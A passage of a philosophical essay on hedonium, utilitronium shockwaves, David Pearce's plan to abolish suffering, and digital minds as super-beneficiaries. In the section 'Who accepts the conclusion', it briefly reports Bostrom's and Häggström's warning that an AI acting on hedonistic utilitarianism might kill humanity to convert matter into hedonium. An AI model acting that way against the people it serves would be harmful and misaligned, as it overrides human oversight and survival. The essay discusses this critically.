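- each brain needs 20 watts and no body (a resting human body uses about 100);
- there is enough suitable matter, which at 1.4 kilograms a brain means about four and a half times the mass of the Earth;
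- each brain feels as much as a living person does, with more pleasure than pain;
- the pleasures of separate brains add up, however many there are and however alike.

The physical assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the answer would still be enormous. The last two assumptions matter more, because the size of the number is irrelevant if the brains feel nothing or if the billionth identical pleasure adds no value.

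These are also still whole brains, not hedonium. Suppose, with invented figures, that the circuitry for pleasure uses 1 per cent of a brain's power, and that a designer can make its pleasure ten times as intense without using more power. Hedonium would then produce 1,000 times as much pleasure per joule as a happy person's brain. The argument therefore counts heavily against ordinary life, because the 20 watts that power one happy person's brain could instead produce as much pleasure as a thousand such people feel.

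*Astronomical Waste* starts from computing power instead. Bostrom takes one published estimate of the computing a star's resources could support, $10^{42}$ operations per second, and divides it by $10^{17}$ operations per second for a human brain. That gives $10^{25}$ minds per star, close to the figure above, but the agreement shows only that the computers he assumes are about half as energy-efficient as brains. In *Superintelligence* he uses $10^{47}$ operations per second for a star like the Sun and a more cautious $10^{18}$ for each mind, which raises the result to $10^{29}$.

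Bostrom then multiplies by the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he puts at about $10^{13}$. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses about $10^{38}$ potential lives, or around $10^{29}$ a second. For readers who doubt that computers could host people, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than $10^{13}$ potential lives a second.

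He was counting worthwhile lives with experiences much like ours, not units of pleasure. He argues that people who value relationships, character or beauty should also regret the waste, provided they don't give less weight to one person's welfare because many others are happy too. These numbers therefore give people with many different moral views a reason to care about settling space, but a reason to favour hedonium only if they already accept the rest of the argument.

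### The utilitronium shockwave

A utilitarian who accepts the argument for one star has no reason to stop at one. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce explains that the "shockwave" refers to von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. They would spread through our galaxy and then the Local Supercluster at or near the speed of light, converting matter into utilitronium. Anyone in their path would have little warning, because no signal could reach them much sooner than the probes.

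Speed matters because the universe's expansion is accelerating, so galaxies that are reachable now will become permanently unreachable. Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about $6 \times 10^{18}$ stars, while probes at 99 per cent of light speed could reach about $2 \times 10^{20}$. Pearce doubts that the wave could go much beyond our supercluster. On Bostrom's figures that is far too pessimistic, since the supercluster holds only about two millionths of the stars that even the slower probes could reach.

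Pearce argues that classical utilitarians can't dismiss the shockwave as remote. If they may not discount the future, and the conversion is technically feasible, they seem obliged to work towards it even if it is thousands of years away. He adds that utilitarians have overlooked this because their theory began as an ethic for legislators, who could never have rebuilt matter. His argument is right but incomplete, because classical utilitarianism only requires us to produce the greatest sum. Concluding that we should send out probes also takes steps 4 to 6, or some biological substitute. A utilitarian who thinks that complex minds feel the most pleasure per joule would send out very different probes.

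Pearce also suggests that classical utilitarians are more worrying than negative utilitarians, whom critics have long accused of wanting to destroy the world to end suffering. In his view, a negative utilitarian has no further duties once suffering is gone, whereas a classical utilitarian must still convert everything, including us, into hedonium. This is less reassuring given that he told Raal he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering.

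### Who accepts the conclusion

Most writers who have worked out the case for hedonium don't endorse it. Shulman describes what would follow for a certain kind of hedonistic utilitarian but doesn't say he is one. Bostrom thinks that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, an AI that did only what was morally permissible might well kill us all, because running human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. He would rather keep at least a galaxy for humans.

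Häggström derives the same outcome while asking whether a superintelligent AI would discover the moral truth and obey it. This would require that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent who learns it will act on it. Häggström points out that building such an AI would doom us if the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism. If the AI wouldn't follow the true morality of its own accord, its designers would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold, so he uses hedonium mainly to warn people who expect moral truth to keep us safe.

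Raal, who leans towards classical utilitarianism, comes closer to accepting it. He said he would choose the shockwave over a lifeless world, and Pearce replied, "Me too." But it is easy to prefer bliss to nothing. Pearce is also more willing than most to defend the appeal of the state itself. He observes that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lost their sense of identity during it, and he wonders why anyone would want a far greater ecstasy to stop. He thinks hedonium doesn't appeal to people partly because they don't expect to survive the conversion. That explains why someone might not want to become hedonium, but not why people who will be dead by then are also unmoved by the prospect.

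Others treat the derivation as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a theory by deducing something absurd from it. *Hedonic Utilitarianism* asks us to suppose that keeping mouse brains in bliss for about ten years is the most energy-efficient way to produce pleasure. The theory would then require us to turn the Earth into a mouse-brain factory and wipe out all other life, except for a few humans to run it, and perhaps go on to build a Dyson sphere of mouse brains. A hedonist can reply that jars and electrodes are disgusting and that our disgust is no guide to how the mice feel. This reply has some force, but the example would still trouble many people if the brains were beautiful, because they object to losing everything else.

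### Why a believer would wait

Even someone who accepts every step of the argument has good reasons not to start converting matter now. Nobody knows how to make hedonium or what it would consist of. Pearce told Raal that a universe of tiny, separate specks of pleasure would differ greatly from one containing large, unified, blissful minds, and that we can't say what a shockwave would involve until we understand how experiences become unified. It makes sense to answer these questions first, because the conversion would probably destroy anyone who could correct a mistake.

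Because so much is at stake, a utilitarian should also care more about whether colonisation happens at all than about how soon. Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. He calculates that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also notes in *Superintelligence* that computers could do more with the same energy once the universe has cooled, so a patient hedonist might collect energy early and use it later.

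Hedonium would have little practical use. Pearce argues that intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, which a uniformly blissful mind can't do. He concludes that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work toward minds whose happiness varies with their circumstances. A commenter on Shulman's essay argues that if colonists spread without central coordination, those who turn their resources into hedonium will be outcompeted by those who use them to reproduce, and little hedonium will ever exist. Anyone who wants to create hedonium would therefore have to win that competition first, using minds that can plan and fight.

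Such minds would still be needed after the conversion was complete. Collectors wear out, stars die, and a rival might arrive from elsewhere. Hedonium can't notice any of this, so something else has to look after it for as long as it lasts. In the mouse-brain factory, the few remaining humans do that job. Machines that feel nothing might do it with fewer resources, and a strict maximiser would then have no reason to keep the humans either.

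## Pearce's hedonistic imperative: life that never falls below neutral

David Pearce wants minds that, unlike hedonium, can look after themselves and each other, and can do so without ever feeling bad. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposes using biotechnology first to end suffering in every creature capable of it, and then to raise well-being far above anything humans now feel. In 1995 he predicted that the last unpleasant experience on Earth would happen before the year 4000, perhaps as a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate, and that our descendants would be able to date it exactly.

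Pearce argues that pain and discontent are common because they helped our ancestors' genes spread, and that this gives us no reason to keep them. Readers needn't share his negative utilitarianism to support the abolition of suffering, since he writes that "an absence of malice" is enough. He now usually speaks of abolishing *involuntary* suffering. In his online posts, Pearce (2026) says it is important to stress freedom of choice, though he expects that "optional suffering" will one day sound as odd as "optional migraines" does now.

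Pearce's timetable has changed less than the technology. In a 2025 interview with William Joy about *The Hedonistic Imperative* thirty years on, he said that suffering would probably last at least several more centuries. Work on editing human embryos had stalled after a scandal over gene-edited babies in China, and cultured meat was reaching shops very slowly. By 2026 he was wondering whether AI could find the right combinations of genes and shorten the wait to decades, but he feared that politics would prevent it.

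Pearce told Joy that he has a "homely story" for conservative audiences, in which you keep your values, relationships and preferences but wake up tomorrow in an extremely good mood. But when Joy asked whether human-like minds had any place in the future, Pearce said no and added that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". Someone can accept the homely story and reject the rest, and most of Pearce's arguments support only the former.

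### Electrodes, drugs or genes

Pearce told Raal that there are three ways to abolish suffering: electrodes, drugs and genes. Electrodes, or wireheading, are the most direct. But wireheads would have little interest in raising children, so a society of them would die out unless it had already cured ageing. Most people also find wireheading repulsive because it seems to trivialize everything else they care about.

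Drugs could lift people's mood and still leave them active. In his manifesto, Pearce takes some encouragement from an accidental discovery in the early 1950s. Doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid, and after a few weeks many of them became exceptionally happy, although few had been depressed before. They didn't need ever larger doses to stay that way. Pearce thinks a good mood drug should likewise work slowly. Nicotine gives only a mild high, but the high arrives about seven seconds after a smoker inhales, and this speed helps make nicotine addictive. He suggests that crack cocaine would cause much less harm if it took ten days to work.

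No existing drug comes close to what Pearce wants. The brain's mu-opioid system has the most to do with how good we feel, but it is also the most closely linked to addiction, which makes it a difficult target. Even a perfect drug would have to be taken for life, and someone could cut off the supply. In his essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, he calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps".

So Pearce prefers genetic changes. Parents would choose or edit embryos to give their children a higher hedonic set point. These children would still want different things and respond to what happened to them, but from a much happier starting point. Pearce lists about a dozen genes that might be enough to "defang" unpleasant experience. He also admits that many genes influence mood, that each of them does other things as well, and that their effects depend on development and environment. Any of these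 difficulties could make the list of edits much longer.

Pearce argues that even custom-made virtual worlds wouldn't make people lastingly happier, because they would drift back to their old set points and become bored and anxious again.

### A higher floor

Pearce illustrates his goal with a scale on which human experience today runs from −10 to +10. After redesign it might run from +70 to +100. Good and bad news would still feel different, but the worst moment of the new life would be far better than the best moment of ours. He calls the variation within this higher range "gradients of bliss" and compares it with lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout.

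The figures are schematic. Pearce told Raal that +70 would be "orders of magnitude" richer than our best experiences, whereas on an ordinary scale it is seven times +10. But the new range spans 30 points instead of 20, so redesigned people could distinguish more levels of well-being than we can, provided they could notice differences as small as those we notice.

Pearce rejects uniform bliss because someone who feels equally wonderful whether she eats or starves has no felt reason to eat, and can't learn from her mistakes. In his 2026 posts he allows that a civilisation could hand all such decisions to unfeeling AI and enjoy constant bliss, but he considers this more radical than his own proposal. He also has a moral reason to keep people alert, since somebody will have to find and help any creatures suffering on other planets.

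Pearce argues that the dips needn't become the new suffering. The lesser of two evils doesn't become pleasant because the alternative is worse, and likewise a lesser delight needn't become painful because a greater one is possible. This is convincing if the scale has a real zero, but a drop from +100 to +70 could hurt if pleasure and pain are only a matter of doing better or worse than expected.

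### Could smaller pleasures do the work of pain?

Pearce's whole programme depends on the claim that what guides behaviour is the *difference* between feelings, not which side of zero they fall on. A simple example supports him. A robot collects trash, and each day it brings home 10, 11 or 13 pieces, all equally often. Its owner trains it with chocolates as rewards and lumps of coal as punishments. Each costs a dollar, and the robot dislikes a lump of coal exactly as much as it likes a chocolate. The owner could use any of these schemes:

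| Pieces collected | One chocolate per piece | Pieces minus 10 | Pieces minus 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +10 | 0 | −1 |
| 11 | +11 | +1 | 0 |
| 13 | +13 | +3 | +2 |
| Cost of one day of each | $34 | $4 | $3 |

Every scheme gives the robot the same incentive to collect more, because the gaps between results are the same. But at these prices, the cheapest scheme puts zero at the median result, and it is the only one that uses punishment. If the cost of a reward or punishment rose with the square of its size, the owner would spend least by putting zero at the mean, about 11.3 pieces, and would punish two results out of three.

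The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has explained animal suffering in a similar way. He argues that strong feelings use energy, so natural selection favours animals that feel roughly neutral most of the time and have intense pleasure or pain only when something important happens. If Ng is right, animals suffer because suffering takes little energy, and a civilisation with abundant resources could replace it even if the alternative used more.

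Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from rewards, has a more general version of this result. Suppose an agent lives for $T$ steps, receives reward $r_t$ at step $t$, and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It tries to maximise the expected value of

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes this total to

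$$G' = G + c\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t.$$

The extra term is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it either. Pearce's redesign could be this kind of change, since $r' = 1.5r + 85$ turns −10 into +70 and +10 into +100. An experience that is neutral today would then feel like +85.

But the result holds only if the agent receives the same bonus at every step whatever it does, cares only about the expected total, and makes choices that don't affect how long it lives. Living things don't meet the last condition.

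Suppose a woman whose days average +2 has 1,000 days left. She can join an expedition that has a 5 per cent chance of killing her at once but will otherwise raise all her remaining days to +3. Ignoring discounting, she can expect a total of 2,000 if she stays at home and 2,850 if she goes, so she should go. After Pearce's redesign, her ordinary days are worth +88 and the improved ones +89.5. She can now expect 88,000 if she stays and about 85,000 if she goes, so she should stay. Pearce predicts that very happy people will have a fierce will to live and will also take on challenges against seemingly impossible odds. If they are strict maximisers, their will to live makes them less likely to take on challenges that could kill them.

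The result also concerns the best policy, not how quickly an agent finds it. A simple learner might start by assuming every option is worth 0 and always pick whichever looks best. If its first choice yields −3, it will try something else, but if that choice yields +70, it will repeat it forever and never discover the option worth +100. A designer can fix this by giving the learner higher initial expectations, so that +70 falls short and it tries other options. It is disputed whether a person could be disappointed in this way and still feel wonderful.

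In some early experiments, rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. One explanation is that a punished rat can infer that the other option is right, whereas a rewarded rat may have chosen correctly for the wrong reason. The advantage disappeared when people chose among four categories instead of two. This suggests that punishment worked better because it carried more information, which supports Pearce's case.

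Some writers who share Pearce's hopes doubt that adding a constant to every reward would change how an agent feels, since it changes nothing the agent does. Functionalists hold that what makes a state pain is the role it plays in the mind. On their view, relabeling −10 as +70 is like switching a thermometer from Celsius to Kelvin, which removes the negative numbers without making anything warmer.

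The computer scientist Len Schubert found the same problem when he tried to imagine a robot that learned only from pleasure. A robot that enjoyed nursing an injured leg would try to get injured, and one that enjoyed escaping injury would look for dangers to escape. Its designers could instead shift its whole scale of feeling upwards, so that an injury was merely less pleasant than health. But if its behaviour stayed the same, the injured robot would still yell for help, and it would be hard to believe that its pain had gone.

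Whether Pearce's proposal could work depends partly on what separates pleasure from pain. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so brains may use one system to register good events and another to register bad ones. If pain is activity in the second system, engineers might be able to move its warnings into the first, as Pearce's gradients require. But pain might instead be a state we urgently want to change, and pleasure one we are content to continue. In that case, a person with a broken leg could feel fine only if she felt no great urgency about the leg.

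Even if these doubts are justified, life could still be much better. A teacher can get good mathematics results by being entertaining or by threatening to fail students, and cheerful people hold down jobs as well as gloomy ones do. It is much less certain that a civilisation could remove pain *entirely*, because some part of it would probably still have to react to disasters much as animals in pain do.

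Pearce concedes in his manifesto that unpleasantness might be indispensable for certain kinds of judgement or self-examination, and that abolition would then appeal to fewer people. Besides gradients of bliss, he proposes using unfeeling implants to detect injuries. Paul Brand's leprosy patients went on harming themselves despite painless warning signals, which is discouraging evidence about any implant that lets its wearer decide whether to respond. The result reveals less about gradients of bliss, because Brand's signals didn't make the patients feel any less happy. Pearce's best evidence is that some people born with little pain or anxiety live fairly ordinary lives. He wants scientists to study these people for hidden pitfalls before anyone tries to reproduce their condition.

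### Lions, contraceptives and gene drives

Most suffering happens to other species, so Pearce's programme has to include them. In 1995 he expected cultured meat to end factory farming within about a century, once people could stop eating animals without giving anything up. Wild animals are a much harder case. They starve, die of thirst and disease, and eat each other alive, and Pearce doesn't think this suffering is acceptable just because it is natural.

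Pearce's original plan was to treat the wilderness as a managed park. Herbivores would live in protected habitats. Long-acting contraceptives would limit their numbers, and genetic engineers would make them happier. Predators would not live there in their present form. Pearce compares cats to psychopaths and says continuing to breed them as they are is indefensible, however beautiful we find them.

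Gene drives have since given Pearce a more powerful tool. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring, but nearly all of them inherit a gene drive, so it can spread through a wild population even if it makes the animals less likely to survive or breed. Pearce told Joy that this could reverse the order he predicted in 1995, so that fast-breeding sea creatures might stop suffering first and humans last. He said the last pain in the world might be felt by someone on a reservation for people who refused gene editing as unnatural.

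The ecological risks are serious. Without predators, herbivores would need contraceptives from their managers indefinitely, and if the programme broke down, their numbers could rise until they starved. A gene drive that had spread across a continent would also be harder to recall than a bad drug. Pearce, replying to worries about the side effects of new drugs, says that researchers will probably make grave errors and should therefore start in the clinic and the laboratory. For ecosystems he would start with small artificial biospheres without predation, but he told Joy that these are still "wholly theoretical". *Wirehead Hedonism* raises the question of whether botched paradise-engineering could make life even worse than it is, but doesn't really answer it.

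Someone who cares about wild animals therefore has a strong reason to support research but only a weak one to release anything soon. The comparison with the present is also less one-sided than Pearce suggests. In 2026 he was delighted by reports that wild mice, frogs and slugs run on wheels for fun. He saw them as a glimpse of what a biosphere based on fun might be like, but they are also evidence that wild animals' lives already contain something worth protecting from a failed experiment.

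### What suffering is supposed to be good for

Pearce rejects the common belief that we couldn't appreciate happiness if we had never been miserable. He points out that some people are in pain or depressed for their entire lives, and that nobody would deny that they suffer just because they have no happiness to compare it with. If misery doesn't need a contrast, it is hard to see why happiness should. Anyone who wants contrast could have it between +70 and +100 on the hedonic scale.

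In *The Other Side of Happiness*, the psychologist Bastian (2018) complains that we try to maximise pleasure and reduce pain without asking what it would mean to succeed completely. We might, for example, lose the growth that comes from hardship. Pearce answers with the case of an artist who lost his legs in an accident and now calls it a blessing, because otherwise he would never have become great. If, before the accident, someone had offered him twenty years of suffering in return for boundless self-development, he would have refused. Pearce concludes that such stories are mostly a way of coping.

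This is a good reply about losing your legs, but a weaker one about smaller troubles. Raal suggested that friction is sometimes useful, as when the trouble of getting a divorce stops people from making rash decisions. Pearce agreed that people as they are now need some unpleasant sanctions, but he thinks graded pleasures could eventually replace them. Redesigned people could still fail, practise and improve. They could not become brave about pain, but that kind of bravery is valuable largely because pain exists.

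Grief is harder to give up. Suppose a friend has a terrible accident. In Pearce's future she would still be happy, though less so than before, and you would be happy too, while working harder to help her recover than any grieving person could. This answers the complaint that happy people would be useless friends, but not the objection that grief is part of loving her and that feeling wonderful beside her hospital bed would be a failure even if it helped.

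Pearce also claims that a happier world would feel more meaningful, since depression makes life feel meaningless and intense pleasure seems to do the opposite. This is plausible as a claim about feelings. But he has also suggested that every second of life could have the thrill of witnessing the Creation. His own argument against uniform pleasure applies equally to uniform meaning, because if even making tea felt that momentous, we couldn't use the feeling to judge what was important.

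### Soma and the happy aliens

Readers often compare Pearce's future with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which rulers keep the population docile with a pleasure drug called soma. Pearce replies that happiness doesn't generally make people docile. He argues that depression is most common among the poor and mania among the upper classes, and that drugs that raise serotonin can make animals rise in the social order and refuse subordinate roles. He concludes that a happier population should be harder to dominate.

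Pearce admits that such simple stories about brain chemistry badly distort the truth, and a link between low mood and low status doesn't show that raising mood would free anyone. The greater problem is that a ruler who controlled the design of a population's genes could choose docility along with happiness, though genes are safer than soma in one way, because no ruler can threaten to cut off the supply. Pearce expects that once people stop ageing, society will have to regulate who has children, and perhaps which traits they have. He finds this abhorrent as a libertarian, but thinks an overcrowded planet would leave little alternative.

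Pearce now believes that the main obstacle to his programme is status quo bias, our tendency to prefer the existing state of affairs just because it exists. To expose this bias, he asks us to imagine meeting an advanced alien civilisation whose members have lived for ages on gradients of bliss. If suffering were as valuable as its defenders claim, we ought to feel sorry for the aliens, but he doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would urge them to bring back depression and agony.

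Pearce has some historical support. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, who called labour pains "a most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". In 1847 a New York medical journal published the view that pain was vital to surgery. Few people would now defend either opinion, and Pearce expects our defences of emotional pain to sound just as quaint one day.

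The alien case is good evidence that we don't value suffering for its own sake. It doesn't show that we should try to become like the aliens, because their transition is already over and, by stipulation, it worked, while we would still have to take the risks of getting there. We could also refuse to inflict agony on contented strangers and still think that they lack something, such as the capacity to grieve. The comparison with surgery is similarly limited, because patients regain their capacity for pain when the anaesthetic wears off.

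### Children who cannot consent

According to reductholism's *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, critics of Pearce's project have concentrated on consent, character-building and coercive eugenics. Pearce insists that nobody will force adults to be happy, but his preferred method changes people before they are born, when they can't consent.

Lack of consent doesn't by itself favour leaving genes alone, because no child consents to an unedited genome either. Some unedited genomes carry a high risk of lifelong depression, and if parents could safely spare a child that, it would be odd to refuse because the child hadn't asked. But an editing error could harm the child for life and pass to her own children. When *Nature* reported the first precise editing of human embryos in June 2026, it described the technique as far from ready for the clinic.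 Choosing among existing embryos would avoid the risk of editing errors, but would limit parents to the genes they already had.

Asking the children later would not settle the matter either. Pearce says that anyone who tried both kinds of life would choose the happier one without hesitation, and that there would be no going back. He is probably right. But people with very high set points would probably approve of their lives whether or not their parents had chosen well, so their approval would be weak evidence that nothing important had been lost.

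Pearce's commitment to choice is hardest to reconcile with his aim of ending suffering when parents could refuse genetic intervention for their children. In his manifesto he compares parents who decline gene therapy for a child likely to become depressed with those who deny a child a lifesaving blood transfusion, and says they may face accusations of child abuse. Thirty years later he told Joy that unless all prospective parents worldwide "submit to germ-line editing", genomes that produce suffering will persist indefinitely. A voluntary programme could prevent an enormous amount of misery, but it would be very unlikely to prevent all of it.

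## Creating beings with a greater capacity for well-being

Pearce wants to raise the mood of existing creatures. Engineers could instead build new minds that turn money, energy and computing power into well-being far more efficiently than any human can. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes to such super-beneficiaries. Some routes work only on particular theories of well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom expect at least one to succeed because there are so many.

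Their definition depends on how efficiently a mind turns resources into well-being, not on how much well-being it has. A digital mind as happy as you are would qualify if it used a hundredth of the resources you do, while a vast mind a thousand times happier than you would not if it used a million times as much. People often confuse these two ideas, but an argument for one may not support the other.

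A super-patient is a being whose moral status is higher than a human's. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that a being's status depends on its psychological capacities and affects how much its interests weigh. On a view like his, a super-patient's mild headache could matter more than a human's bad one. Others think that humans have full moral status and that nothing could have more. If people rank above mice because of capacities that come in degrees, such as foresight, then beings with more of those capacities could presumably rank above people. But status may instead depend on something a being either has or lacks, such as the ability to act on reasons, in which case greater intelligence would not raise it. Shulman and Bostrom don't rely much on super-patients, because their main argument requires only digital minds that have at least human status and gain much more from resources than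 humans do.

### Cheap, numerous and fast

Anyone with spare hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in part of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Owners could also delete outdated minds and immediately replace them with the newest version, so many digital minds might have very short lives. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if dying young is a serious deprivation for someone who could have lived long, these minds would have an especially strong claim to resources.

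This shows that digital minds might outnumber us, but not that any of them is a super-beneficiary. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, written for Arb Research, points out that a large population can produce most of the world's well-being without being efficient, individually or as a group. He allows that Shulman and Bostrom may have put the point about copying in the wrong part of their paper. The mistake matters little to a utilitarian, who cares about totals, but it matters a lot to someone who compares people's claims one at a time, because even among a billion digital minds with ordinary needs, none would have a stronger claim than a human's.

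Efficiency depends partly on the cost of living. Shulman and Bostrom expect computer hardware to become much cheaper than a human brain and body. Digital minds could also enjoy virtual goods instead of houses and cars, and would not face bad weather, disease or ageing. Mathers objects that they give little evidence for this. The brain uses so little power that most of the saving would probably have to come from the body and everything else people need.

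Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could also run thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than ours. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. A mind that fits a thousand years of experience into one calendar year would seem to gain a thousand years of life. Unlike copying a mind, speeding it up would benefit a mind that already exists, so the idea also appeals to people who think we should make existing people happier but have no reason to create new happy people.

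### Stronger pleasures

One route is hedonic skew, which means spending more time in the better states that humans already know. Our pleasures depend on hunger and libido, and they fade with repetition. The pleasure of having higher status than others is scarce by definition. Designers of new minds could remove these limits. Humans could also improve their moods with advanced technology, as Pearce proposes, but changing an existing brain may cost more than designing a new mind, and a radical change might destroy the person it was meant to help.

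Hedonic range means feeling pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom call this more speculative, and support it with a fuller version of the evolutionary argument in Shulman's essay on hedonium:

1. Pleasures and pains move animals to act, and stronger feelings produce more effort.
2. Natural selection should therefore have adjusted the strength of each feeling to produce roughly the effort that best serves reproduction.
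3. Humans can lose their chances of reproducing much faster than they can improve them. A few moments in a fire can end them altogether. Starving takes weeks, so no single meal matters nearly as much, and a minute of mating produces very few children on average.
4. Selection may therefore have made the pain of injury more intense, second for second, than any pleasure.
5. A designer needn't copy this imbalance, and could make pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are unpleasant.

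Some invented figures show how large the difference in step 3 could be. Suppose one of our ancestors could expect to have three more surviving children. If ten seconds in a fire would kill her, each second reduces that expected number by an average of 0.3. If fifteen minutes of mating gives her a 2 per cent chance of a surviving child, each second adds about 0.00002. A second in the fire therefore affects her expected number of surviving children more than 10,000 times as much as a second of mating.

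The argument makes it likely that our worst pains are stronger than our best pleasures, but it gives little indication of how much stronger. It doesn't follow that burning hurts 10,000 times as much as sex pleases, because a feeling only has to be strong enough to outweigh the animal's other desires. A moderate pain might get someone out of a fire as reliably as an agonising one. The argument also implies exceptions, such as the male honeybee, who dies when he mates and whose entire reproductive success therefore depends on a few seconds. If bees feel anything, his pleasure should be extraordinary, though nobody knows how to check.

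The argument also supports aiming only for a pleasure that matches our worst pain. Bliss beyond that would need a separate argument. One might even think a feeling that fills a mind's whole attention is already as intense as a feeling can be. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger, more conscious mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense feeling. This is plausible only if consciousness comes in amounts.

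Mathers worries that removing boredom could, in practice, leave a mind repeating one pleasure forever and doing nothing else. A hedonist could still call such a mind a super-beneficiary. But some objective list theorists think the best lives contain a balance of goods, and a mind that never tires of one good has little reason to move on to another.

### Desires, virtues and the size of minds

If desire theorists are right about well-being, designers could create super-beneficiaries by making minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. This preference is already satisfied and requires no resources. Many desire theorists would not count it, because they exclude unreasonable desires or require people to endorse what they want. Shulman and Bostrom answer that designers could give digital minds ordinary human desires,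 such as for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

Such beings may not need to be conscious. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) argues that if satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it, and anyone who can benefit in this way has a welfare, then some beings that cannot be conscious probably have a welfare too. A hedonist would consider those beings worthless in themselves, however many of their desires we satisfied.

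It is much harder to say what an unusually strong desire would be. Economists represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives a higher number to whatever the agent prefers. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive amount doesn't change the agent's choices, any more than multiplying rewards does in reinforcement learning. A mind that gives 1 to a pressed button and 0 to an unpressed one therefore behaves just like a mind that gives them a million and 0. To say which mind wants the button pressed more, we need a common scale. We could give every agent's preferences equal weight, but this would rule out most super-beneficiaries of this kind and might give a thermostat's preferences as much weight as a person's. We could instead judge the strength of preferences by emotion or psychological complexity. Mathers finds little in either to show that digital minds would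 have stronger preferences than we do.

Objective list theories offer more obvious possibilities. A digital mind might know more than any human and begin life with perfect moral motivation, so that it never did anything wrong. It might also have more friendships, and deeper and much longer-lasting ones. Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas hold that achievements are better when they involve more elaborate plans, with goals nested inside larger goals, and a mind that never lost motivation could pursue plans no human could follow. Perfectionism is harder to apply because, although a digital mind could exercise the capacities characteristic of its kind, it is unclear what doing so to a superhuman degree would mean.

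The last route is to change the size of the mind. Suppose that a mind costing $c$ has well-being $c^{\alpha}$, measuring both in human units. A budget $B$ buys $B/c$ such minds, so total well-being is

$$\frac{B}{c} \times c^{\alpha} = B\,c^{\alpha - 1}.$$

If $\alpha$ is more than 1, well-being grows faster than the resources a mind uses, so a few giant minds would produce the most well-being from the same resources; if it is less than 1, many tiny minds would. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if something special happened at our size, such as crossing a threshold for consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence. Even if our size were the most efficient, our brains might not have the best structure. For example, much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

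People often object that well-being may grow more slowly than computation. This would count against giant minds but in favour of tiny ones, provided that many small pleasures add up. Suppose well-being scales as computation to the power $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A mind that uses a million times as much computation as a human then has only a thousand times the well-being, so it is a thousandth as efficient per unit of computation. One that uses a hundredth as much computation as a human has a tenth of the well-being, which makes it ten times as efficient as the human.

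The routes depend on different theories of well-being:

| Route | Where it works |
|---|---|
| Fast copying | Any theory, but it raises the group's total and not one mind's efficiency |
| Low cost of living | Any theory |
| Subjective speed | Clearest on hedonism, doubtful on desire theories |
| Hedonic skew and range | Hedonism, and partly on any theory that counts pleasure as one good |
| Cheap or strong preferences | Desire theories |
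| Objective goods and flourishing | Objective list theories and perfectionism |
| Mind size | Any theory, depending on how the relevant goods grow with size |

### What one person's month could buy

Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical example in which the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. Those minds would get $10 \times 12 = 120$ months of life in place of one. If they were as happy as the person, the same energy would produce 120 times as much well-being.

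Now suppose that the minds also run 1,000 times faster than a human and that their pleasures are ten times as intense. Multiplying all the factors together, to get 1.2 million, would overstate the gain because faster minds need more resources. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that, up to very high speeds, doubling a mind's speed would require nearly twice as much hardware. If energy use rises in the same way, the energy that supports 120 months at normal speed would support only 0.12 months, or less than four days, at 1,000 times that speed. The minds would fit 120 months of experience into those few days, so the extra speed would leave the total unchanged.

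| Assumption | Calculation | Well-being compared with one human month |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is free | $120 \times 1{,}000 \times 10$ | 1,200,000 |
| Speed costs energy in proportion | $0.12 \times 1{,}000 \times 10$ | 1,200 |
| Speed costs energy and only clock time counts | $0.12 \times 10$ | 1.2 |

Speed changes how much a single mind can gain from being rich. With enough hardware, a digital mind could experience a thousand extra years of life within a single year, which no human billionaire can buy. As long as it could keep buying speed, it would get nearly the same benefit from each extra unit of resources, so the diminishing returns in Edgeworth's model would take much longer to set in.

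Intensity is the least certain factor. Engineers can test whether hardware becomes cheaper or faster, but nobody has shown that a mind could feel pleasures ten times as intense as ours, or how we would recognise them if it did. Without that factor, the middle estimate falls to 120, which is still a huge advantage.

### Felt time and clock time

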